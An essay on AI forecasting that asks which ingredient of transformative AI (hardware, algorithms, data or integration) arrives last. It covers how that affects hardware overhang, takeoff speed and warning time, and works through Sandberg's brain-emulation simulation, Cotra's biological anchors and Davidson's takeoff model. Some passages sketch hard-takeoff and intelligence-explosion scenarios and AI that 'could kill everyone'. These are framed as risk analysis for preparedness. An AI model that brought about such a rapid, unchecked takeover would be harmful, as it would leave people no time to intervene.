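# How the last missing ingredient affects warning time before transformative AI

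## Ingredients, overhangs and warning time

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Building it requires enough computing hardware, algorithms that use the hardware well, data to learn from, and the work of joining these parts into a usable system. These ingredients improve at different speeds, so one will probably become good enough after all the others. Which one comes last affects how much of the others has accumulated by then, and how long governments, companies and the public have to prepare.

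Imagine two worlds that reach the same AI in 2040. In the hardware-last world, researchers have had the method since 2036 but cannot afford to run it properly. As chips get cheaper each year, they build partial, expensive versions, and anyone who knows the method can extend the price curve to estimate roughly when the full version will be affordable. In the algorithm-last world, chips are plentiful by 2036, but nobody has the method until a research group finds it in 2040. Nobody could have predicted that date from chip prices. By then, data centres hold four more years of chip production, and the group can run its method on as much of it as it can rent.

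The algorithm-last world may well get less warning. Chips need factories, buildings and power lines, which outsiders can see, while an idea leaves no such trace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database that draws on satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, described an extreme version of the algorithm-last world, in which one hard-to-predict theoretical discovery, nearly costless to implement, makes general AI possible with existing hardware and software. No clear plan for building it appears beforehand, so governments have none to notice. Levin and Maas thought this less likely than a visible period of large-scale engineering, because the closest precedents, such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, all went through one. The algorithm-last world also won't always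 get less warning than the hardware-last one, because an idea can show promise in public for years before it works, and a hardware shortage can end quickly if a rich state decides to spend.

### The four ingredients

Hardware means the chips, plus the power and buildings that keep them running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a common unit. That total had tripled in a year. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips take some months to install.

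Algorithms are the procedures developers use to train and run a system. Better ones do the same job with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over two years, the saving would be between 9-fold and 3,600-fold. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency gains can accumulate within one paradigm, a basic way of building AI such as training large language models. If the last missing ingredient is an algorithm, it might be another such gain or a new paradigm.

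AI systems learn from data, and good data can run short even when data in general does not. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on what happens when developers use more computing power to run models, gives an example from court documents. Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because it could not match OpenAI's GPT-4 otherwise. The indexed web still held about thirty times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level model needs, but apparently too little of it was good enough.

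Integration has a technical half, joining components into one working system, and an adoption half, fitting that system into organisations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) faced the technical half while writing *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models produced most of the prose in late 2025, but people had to steer dozens of rounds of drafting, checking and revision across the different models. Sarma and colleagues expected software to take over much of that coordination. Adoption may be slower, since they also report a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

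### The latest date

Write H, A, D and I for the dates on which hardware, algorithms, data and integration become sufficient. The arrival date T is the latest of the four:

T = max(H, A, D, I)

The last ingredient, or final bottleneck, is the one with the latest date. Suppose data suffices in 2034, hardware in 2036, integration in 2038 and the algorithm in 2040. Then T is 2040. Getting the data five years sooner would not change T, but getting the algorithm five years sooner would bring T forward by two years, to 2038, because integration would then be the last ingredient. Anders Sandberg used the same rule in a simulation of brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software.

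The four dates are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the hardware condition as an inequality: developers can deploy a capability only when the computing power it requires is no greater than what existing infrastructure supports. Construction raises the supply, and algorithmic progress lowers the requirement. How much hardware is enough therefore depends on the algorithm, and developers can to some degree make up for a shortage of one ingredient with more of another.

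### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of one ingredient, beyond what the system needs, that becomes useful as soon as the last ingredient arrives. It can be data or half-finished software, but most of the literature is about hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many copies of powerful AI by the time developers finish the software. A large number of powerful systems would then probably exist soon after the first. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which developers finish the software before the hardware to run it has become cheap. In that case the first powerful system is very expensive, and such systems stay rare for a while.

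Writers on AI use "overhang" inconsistently. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that several people took "compute overhang" to mean that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. It calls that reading useless, since very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, and suggests instead the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Some of this ambiguity goes away if overhang is defined as the hardware available on the arrival date, T, divided by the hardware that the first sufficient system needs. If the stock of hardware grows by a factor g each year and became sufficient at date H, the overhang at arrival is g raised to the power (T − H).

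The table shows this calculation for the two worlds, using invented dates. In both, the AI is the same and the stock of AI hardware triples every year.

| Illustrative case | Hardware last | Algorithm last |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm suffices | 2036 | 2040 |
| Hardware suffices | 2040 | 2036 |
| Arrival | 2040 | 2040 |
| Hardware overhang at arrival | 3⁰ = 1 | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Hardware for ten times as many copies | 2.1 years after arrival | 1.9 years before arrival |
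| Hardware for 81 times as many copies | 4 years after arrival | on arrival |

The 2.1 years is ln 10 / ln 3, the time a stock that triples every year takes to grow tenfold. So in the hardware-last world, the population of sufficient systems reaches ten times its initial size about two years after the first one appears, and 81 times after about four. In the algorithm-last world, those four years pass before the system exists, so nobody can use them to study it.

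Tripling each year is a fair guess at current growth. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while its more recent figures show the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, a rate of 3.3 gives an overhang of about 119, and 2.5 gives 39. The conclusion holds at either rate, but is more sensitive to what happens after arrival. If developers also cut the cost of running each copy threefold every year, tenfold growth in the hardware-last world takes about one year instead of two.

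The figure of 1 for the hardware-last world has a larger problem. It assumes that running the system uses up the hardware, but training may need far more, and those chips are free once training ends. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, whose authors oppose racing towards superhuman AI, makes this objection. Forethought cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. A shortage of training hardware could therefore end with many copies running on the first day. The effect shrinks if each copy needs a lot of computing to do its work, since a hundredfold increase in computing per task cuts the number of copies a hundredfold.

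The figure of 81 counts all the world's hardware, and no developer has all of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI hardware at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In the algorithm-last world, a developer with OpenAI's share would still have a big surplus, with 8 to 12 times the required hardware. To get the rest, it would have to persuade the owners to rent or sell their chips, or steal them.

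There is also reason to doubt that large overhangs would last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his suggestion that progress could become very easy if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. A commenter on the post asked why anyone would have left such useful resources unused until then. Bostrom imagined a new human-level AI that improves quickly by reading the whole internet, but the commenter replied that an AI would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. Another reader suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it is complete, so extra hardware and text would not help its predecessors. The same reader conceded that this does not explain why the algorithm would start working so suddenly.

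When the algorithm is the last ingredient, nobody can measure the overhang in advance. Analysts can count chips, but they cannot know how many chips each copy will need until someone has the algorithm. People in that world could calculate the 81 in the table only in 2040.

### Date, abruptness and notice

Arguments about AI forecasts often conflate when transformative AI arrives, how large the jump is when it does, and how much notice people get. These can vary separately. The two worlds above have the same arrival date but differ in the size of the jump and the amount of notice. A later date does not by itself give more notice. If arrival moves from 2040 to 2050 and the first recognisable sign also comes ten years later, people have no more time to respond.

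Abruptness is easiest to discuss in terms of a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure people already cared about. If a measure has been tripling every year and one advance multiplies it by 81, that advance is worth four years. The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, even though overall performance was improving steadily. Such a jump can matter a great deal to someone planning around that one skill but hardly show in a broad index. An overhang makes a discontinuity possible but does not ensure one. If the first version of a new algorithm works badly and researchers need five years to improve it, they will put the spare chips to use gradually.

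Hardware is one of the things that could shorten takeoff, the period in which AI goes from clearly useful to far beyond human ability. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists abundant hardware as one route to a hard takeoff, which is too rapid for any human intervention, and gradually increasing hardware as one route to a soft takeoff, which leaves people time to intervene. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers another route to a fast takeoff, in which AI systems do AI research, improve their own software and so become better researchers. Dangerous capabilities could then appear very suddenly, even without a jump at any point. For example, a quantity that doubles every month grows smoothly but is 4,096 times larger after a year.

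Warning time is the time between a sign that a given audience could recognise and the arrival of transformative AI. It can be long even when the change is abrupt. For example, astronomers predict eclipses to the minute years ahead, and a huge data centre that takes three years to build might come into operation within a week. Warning time can also be short when the change is gradual, if all the progress happens inside one company.

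The phrase "a given audience" is needed because developers, governments and the public see different things. Suppose a laboratory in the algorithm-last world gets its new method to work in a small test in January 2040, briefs its government in July, and launches the full system in December. The developers have eleven months of warning, the government has five, and the public has none. Sarma and colleagues expect a similar imbalance for one of the most important signs, the share of AI research done by AI, because laboratories can measure it directly while outsiders have to infer it from far less reliable signals.

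How well a government can see transformative AI coming also depends on the hardware overhang. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that abundant cheap hardware would let more organisations build a superhuman system, possibly including small teams with little money. If hardware is scarce, the likely builders are few, rich and visible, so officials know whom to ask. Scarcity might also produce evidence that officials would find hard to dismiss. Forethought points out that if the first human-level systems cost more to run than the workers they could replace, safety researchers could study them, and developers could demonstrate them to political leaders, before the systems had any transformative effect.

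## Brain emulation as a worked model of the final bottleneck

Four years before Anders Sandberg simulated when brain emulation might arrive, he and Carl Shulman gave a conference talk about whether hardware or software would delay human-level AI longer. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an argument that several prominent AI researchers had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. According to this argument, computers more powerful than the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and someone will probably write the software within twenty years after that.

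### Easy software and hard software

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk, Sandberg thought the hardware could plausibly arrive on schedule, perhaps by 2040. He was less sure about the software, because having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to run an AI on it. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, though better software had often helped more. Sandberg suggested that AI needs rare inventions that must come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

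Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the software were easy and if it were hard, without trying to settle which is true. They assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it runs on, since more hardware allows faster, larger or more numerous copies.

If the software is easy, researchers will succeed about as soon as they can afford the hardware. The first human-level AI will then need one of the largest computers anyone can buy, leaving little computing power for more copies. AI may still improve itself in an intelligence explosion, but at first only as fast as the supply of hardware grows.

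If the software is hard to write, hardware keeps improving for years after it becomes powerful enough to run the software. Whoever finally writes it can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. AI arrives later, but the intelligence explosion can be sudden.

Under the overhang formula, the overhang is 1 if the software is ready by H, the date on which hardware suffices. If the software comes twenty years after H and hardware doubles every two years, the overhang is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and it grows with every further year of delay. Shulman and Sandberg therefore concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

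Sandberg thought the late, sudden case was dangerous. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to take risks. He mentioned a few responses, including slowing hardware progress and working harder on brain emulation in the hope that hardware would be its last missing ingredient. But he admitted that the neuroscience might come last, in which case emulation would have the same overhang.

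A large overhang would not necessarily lead to a sudden explosion. If 10,000 human researchers cannot do ten years of work in one year, then 10,000 copies of an AI researcher may also spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Running the copies faster would speed up their thinking, but perhaps not the experiments. The argument also depends on hardware continuing to grow after H, and on people knowing roughly how much of it is enough. If chips stopped improving soon after H, the software could arrive decades later without any large overhang. If human-level AI needed far more computing than expected, hardware could be the last ingredient to arrive. Sandberg's later simulation allows for both possibilities.

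### How the simulation works

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail, working out what its parts do, and running a model of the whole brain on a computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when this might become possible. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results are spread. The method suits brain emulation because the necessary components are fairly clear. Emulation needs hardware, scanning to supply the data, and neuroscience to turn a scan into something a computer can run, which is roughly the role of algorithms. Sandberg did not estimate a separate date for integrating these components.

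Each scenario goes through the same steps:

1. Draw the level of detail at which a model has to copy the brain. The average is the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, but some draws are coarser and others go down towards individual molecules. The level determines C, the computing power that one emulation needs to run in real time.
2. Draw a budget B for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
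3. Draw a hardware trend M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg resampled historical data compiled by Koh and Magee and fitted S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Hardware suffices when M(t) × B first reaches C.
4. Draw a year within the next three decades in which serious research on brain-scale scanning begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years.
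5. Draw a date for the neuroscience, counted from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of thirty years, because nobody knows how long an open-ended scientific problem will take.
6. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of brain emulation.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the arrivals fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. The hardware never became good enough in 20% of scenarios.

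The hardware trend is by far the least certain input. For 2100, the 90% interval runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar, a range of about 37 orders of magnitude.

### Which input comes last

Hardware was the last input to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that these shares depend heavily on the model. He repeated the analysis with an older hardware dataset compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a pure exponential curve that never levels off.

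| | S-curves, Koh and Magee data | S-curves, Nordhaus data | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | in most scenarios |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |
| Hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | does not happen |

The Nordhaus data give a much gloomier long-run outlook for hardware, yet in that column hardware is last less often and emulation arrives slightly sooner. This is probably because the shares cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. They can hardly cover all of them, since hardware never suffices in 51% of the Nordhaus scenarios and is last in only 32%. With the gloomier data, many of the scenarios with slow hardware drop out of the count, leaving those in which hardware improved quickly.

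With the failures included, hardware either comes last or never suffices in about 65% of cases using the Koh and Magee data (20% plus 56% of the other 80%) and about 67% using the Nordhaus data (51% plus 32% of the other 49%). The two datasets therefore give similar estimates of how often hardware is the obstacle, but different estimates of how often it is a permanent one.

The exponential fit makes a bigger difference. It follows the long-run trend and largely ignores the faster growth after 2000, so hardware improves slowly and generally arrives last. Sandberg pointed out that a steeper exponential would bring hardware sooner and make scanning and neuroscience matter more. He could have produced a steeper curve by fitting only part of the data, but his choice of starting point would then have determined the result.

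### Copies and warning

Sandberg measured the overhang by counting how many emulations $1 million would buy when emulation first arrived. He chose that sum because an emulation that cost about that much would begin to compete economically with a human worker.

When hardware comes last, $1 million always buys between 0.001 and 1 emulations at arrival. This follows from the budgets he assumed, which range from $1 million to $1 billion. At arrival the whole budget B buys exactly one emulation, so $1 million buys 1,000,000 / B of one. The simulation therefore adds no evidence that hardware-last arrivals are gentle. It assumes that developers start the first emulation as soon as they can afford it, which is what Shulman and Sandberg had assumed about AI.

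When scanning or neuroscience comes last, there is no such ceiling. The most typical outcomes stay below 1,000 emulations for $1 million, but the top quarter reach several billion, at less than a tenth of a cent each, and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. The most extreme results occur when the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes after hardware has improved for a long time. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these results.

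He also expected the warning time to differ. If hardware is the last ingredient to arrive, researchers already know how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model, so they can emulate small animals while a human brain is still too expensive. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many. If the cost rises in proportion and computing per dollar doubles every two years, it would take about twenty years after the first mouse emulation for a human emulation to cost the same amount, which gives people who saw the first one that long to prepare.

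The twenty-year wait applies only if nobody spends more, though. If the first mouse emulation costs $1 million to run, a human emulation would cost about $1.2 billion in the same year, close to the top of Sandberg's own range of budgets. A government convinced by the mouse emulation could avoid most of the wait by paying that much.

If neuroscience is last, neither animal nor human emulations will work until someone learns how to turn a scan into a working brain. Sandberg thought the breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after so many years without visible progress that society had stopped watching the field. The hardware to run human emulations would already exist. If scanning is last, the concern is instead that scans might be rare at first, so that a few people's brains become the templates for a great many emulations.

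The neuroscience case could be less abrupt. Researchers might understand a worm's brain well enough to emulate it, then need ten more years for a fly and another fifteen for a mouse, because each brain has cell types and ways of learning that the previous one lacked. Outsiders could then follow progress from one animal to the next, much as in the hardware case. Sandberg's model has only one date for neuroscience, so it cannot represent the difference between this gradual progress and a single late insight.

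### Early or late

The dates in the 2010 talk and the 2014 simulation appear to conflict. In the talk, emulation arrived earlier if hardware was the limit, but in the simulation hardware-limited cases tend to come later than the others.

Both results follow from the rule that the last input to be ready sets the arrival date, but they differ in which input's date is uncertain. Suppose hardware is certain to be sufficient in 2040 and the software could be ready in either 2030 or 2060. AI arrives in 2040 if hardware is last and in 2060 if software is last, so it arrives earlier when hardware is last. Now suppose the neuroscience is certain to be ready in 2050 and hardware could be sufficient in either 2040 or 2080. Emulation arrives in 2050 if neuroscience is last and in 2080 if hardware is last, so it arrives later when hardware is last.

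The 2010 argument is close to the first example. It takes a date for cheap human-level hardware and asks how much longer the software might take. The simulation is closer to the second. In it, research has to start within thirty years, by about 2044, and scanning seldom takes more than another thirty, so scanning is nearly always ready by the mid-2070s. The time needed for the neuroscience varies more, but it starts from the same year. Hardware has no such deadline, because the required level of detail might be very fine and progress might be very slow. Sandberg gave the same two reasons, the limit on the starting year and a long tail of scenarios in which hardware only just reaches the requirement.

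The exponential fit even produces a late and smooth arrival, the combination that the talk had called hard to argue for. Emulation arrives around 2115, hardware is generally the last ingredient, and the overhang is mild. This result only requires dropping the assumption that enough hardware will be cheap by the middle of the century. A long wait therefore implies a sudden jump only if hardware has been sufficient for much of that time, which is hard to know when nobody has a working system.

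### Guesses, and events since

Sandberg described the results as mostly a combination of "the author's own guesses", so the 56% probability that hardware comes last is not a measurement. The model is useful for working out what a set of guesses implies and how much the answer changes when one of them does, but it can't test whether the guesses are right. It also assumes that the neuroscience can be solved, so its results are not evidence that brain emulation is possible. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate much better how long the neuroscience will take. To estimate how long a scientific problem will take, forecasters need to compare it with similar problems, and they may not know which problems are similar until it is nearly solved.

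Some of Sandberg's simplifications now look doubtful. He left out storage because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing power was. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that for mammal-sized brains the main hardware limits are memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips. It estimates that a single modern AI chip can do the calculations for a simple mouse model, about 0.1 petaflop per second, but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory, while the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes. Sandberg also put no budget limit on scanning, which helps explain why it so seldom comes last. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) estimates by simple extrapolation that the first complete wiring diagram of a human brain would cost about $100 billion. Sandberg's model also leaves out energy, although in some of its scenarios one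 emulation would use more than the world's electricity production at the time.

Hardware no longer looks like the most obvious obstacle. Researchers at Fudan University have already run a crude model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. Schons thinks about 20,000 chips would be enough for the simplest kind of human-scale model. If such a model were good enough, the world would already have roughly a thousand times the hardware needed, based on Epoch AI's count of chips sold.

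It probably isn't detailed enough, and nobody knows how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. An emulation might need to include particular proteins, hormones or brain cells other than neurons. If it has to track very fine molecular detail, it will need enormously more computing power, and hardware could still be the last ingredient to arrive. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely ever to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, which is roughly what simulating all the proteins would take.

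For now, the shortage of data is more serious. Researchers have become much better at mapping wiring. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped, in the 1980s, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026 a large consortium published a wiring map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map is the largest of a whole brain so far and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

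Recording what neurons do is harder, because the animal has to be alive. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to follow each one. Even in *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them, and fewer when the worm can move freely. The announcement of the finished report, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, describes a widening gap between the size of the brains researchers can map and how much of those brains' activity they can record.

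In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from an earlier wiring map of the fruit fly brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single number, which they adjusted by trial and error. The model correctly reproduced parts of the fly's response to sugar, which suggests that wiring alone carries a lot of information. But most of the simulated brain was silent, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the connections' exact strength and delay or the neurons' electrical properties.

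The animal models that Sandberg hoped would serve as a warning are also easy to misread. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly called it a work in progress and a first step. Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reported that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team had trained a model based on a worm's wiring to control a simulated fly's body. A fly that walks convincingly on screen is therefore weak evidence of a fly emulation, because training can make up for the wrong wiring. After the September map came out, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations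 he could trace to a source did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and could not play others.

A better sign would be a model that predicts how a real animal's neurons respond when researchers switch some of them on or off, without separate training for each test. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years. On that schedule, the public would have a decade or more between the first accurate emulation of a small brain and the first of a human brain, even though the hardware for a simple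 human model nearly exists today. Most of that time would be spent preparing, scanning and recording from tissue, and Schons doubts that AI can speed up those steps as much as it speeds up software.

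## The case that computing hardware will be last

The case that hardware will be last for AI that learns from data is that developers already have a method that works and mainly need to scale it up. Astral Codex Ten gave a short version of this argument in the discussion under *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its February 2026 review of an influential forecast. In three years, AI had gone from being unable to count to ten reliably to winning mathematics competitions, and its ability seemed to rise with effective compute. Developers were on track to increase effective compute by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by 2030. Astral Codex Ten therefore expected AI to improve by about as much again, which would intuitively make it smarter than people.

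People who hold this view expect researchers to keep making training more efficient, and they count each gain as if it were extra hardware. But they deny that anyone needs a new paradigm. In the formula for the arrival date, they would say that A has already passed and that better efficiency brings H forward.

### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer can check part of this argument cheaply. It trains a series of small models, each with ten times as much computing as the one before, and measures their loss, the average error in predicting text they have not seen. The results usually lie close to a curve known as a scaling law:

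L = L₀ + a / Cᵇ

Here C is the computing used in training and L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes. The developer finds a and b by fitting the curve to the small models. Suppose the removable part of the error is 1.00 for the first model, 0.80 for the second and 0.64 for the third. Each tenfold increase in computing leaves 80% of the removable error, so a model trained with a hundred times as much computing as the third should get down to about 0.41. The developer can predict this before paying for the large run, and anyone who follows chip prices can estimate when somebody will be able to afford it.

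Loss is a poor guide to which jobs a model can do, however. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more practical measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Early in 2026 the figure was around six hours and was doubling about every five months, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, models would manage tasks that take a person a month (about 170 hours) two years later, and tasks that take a year (about 2,000 hours) after three and a half years. That would be useful warning, but the trend had already changed once. Around 2024 developers began to let models do more computing before answering, and task length started to grow faster, so forecasts based on the trend up to 2023 would have given dates that were too late.

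### Biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten was looking back at the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford that much. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra based several guesses about the requirement on biology, such as the computing done by a human brain, or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted and combined these guesses, then compared the result with the growth of effective compute. Her central estimate for transformative AI was the early 2050s.

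By early 2026 most forecasters expected an earlier date, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Critics had mostly attacked Cotra's biological guesses, but these mattered little. Her estimate would barely have changed if she had kept only the guess based on the human brain, with a planning horizon of hours to days. She was also fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Over six years, training becomes about 5 times more efficient at 30% a year and 729 times more efficient at 200%.

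Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She based it mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than a general system. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is higher for hard tasks like frontier AI.

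A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had got this number right. The reply was that only one suitable study existed, so she had little choice. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, changed about five other things. That shows the model could have given other answers, but it isn't evidence about her motives.

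The error matters for warning time because the hardware-last world is supposed to be the predictable one. Cotra predicted chips and prices reasonably well, yet her forecast still seems to have been about twenty years too late. Predicting when hardware will suffice also requires knowing how much computing power the algorithms will need by then, which is much harder for outsiders to see than chips and prices.

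### Davidson's takeoff model

Whereas Cotra forecast a date, Tom Davidson's model, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long takeoff will take. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a replacement for everyone who does the task.

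The model measures the gap between these two points in effective compute. Davidson guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do all tasks would take 10³⁶ operations and training AI able to do 20% of them would take 10³², a gap of 10,000-fold. The evidence on the gap's size is weak and conflicting. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and apes suggest about 100-fold. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training, suggests closer to 100,000-fold. Davidson thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

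Developers cross the gap by raising the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first estimated how long the four tenfold steps would take if AI did not help. Developers could cover the first step quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run. The other three would take two and a half years each, for a total of about eight years. A more careful version that included further bottlenecks gave twelve years. When he assumed that AI would do a growing share of the research and raise economic output, the estimate fell to about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of about three years.

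| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 90% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation with a much lower training requirement | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The second row shows that takeoff is shorter if the AI is easier to train. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's systems to the finished one, so a low training requirement rules out a wide gap. A low requirement also means that the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so it can grow quickly. Davidson's own judgement has a wider spread than the simulation because he allowed for sudden jumps, which he gave about a 6% chance, and for delays in gathering data and deploying AI.

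A median of three years may overstate the warning a government would get. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations adopted it wherever it was profitable, but they might take years to do so while developers carried on training. Davidson expected the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implied, and possibly negative. A government that waited for the economic statistics might therefore get no warning. His full *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same point about growth figures, which may respond only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

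The model can't show that hardware will be last, because it assumes something close to that. It leaves out data, and it assumes that even the algorithms of 2020 could have produced transformative AI with enough computing power. Its results apply only if those assumptions hold.

Effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Astral Codex Ten. Without any speedup from AI, a 10,000-fold gap takes 7.2 years to cross at the expected rate and 3.9 years at the higher one. The faster growth therefore brings forward the date of transformative AI and cuts the warning time by almost half.

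In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got full automation in about 2030. The faster growth in those figures by itself moved the date only from around 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed several thousand times less training than Davidson had assumed. That judgement is hard to check, and the 2030 date depends heavily on it.

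### Chips, power, memory and money in 2026

Developers are using more hardware as fast as they can get it. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI forecasts that capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

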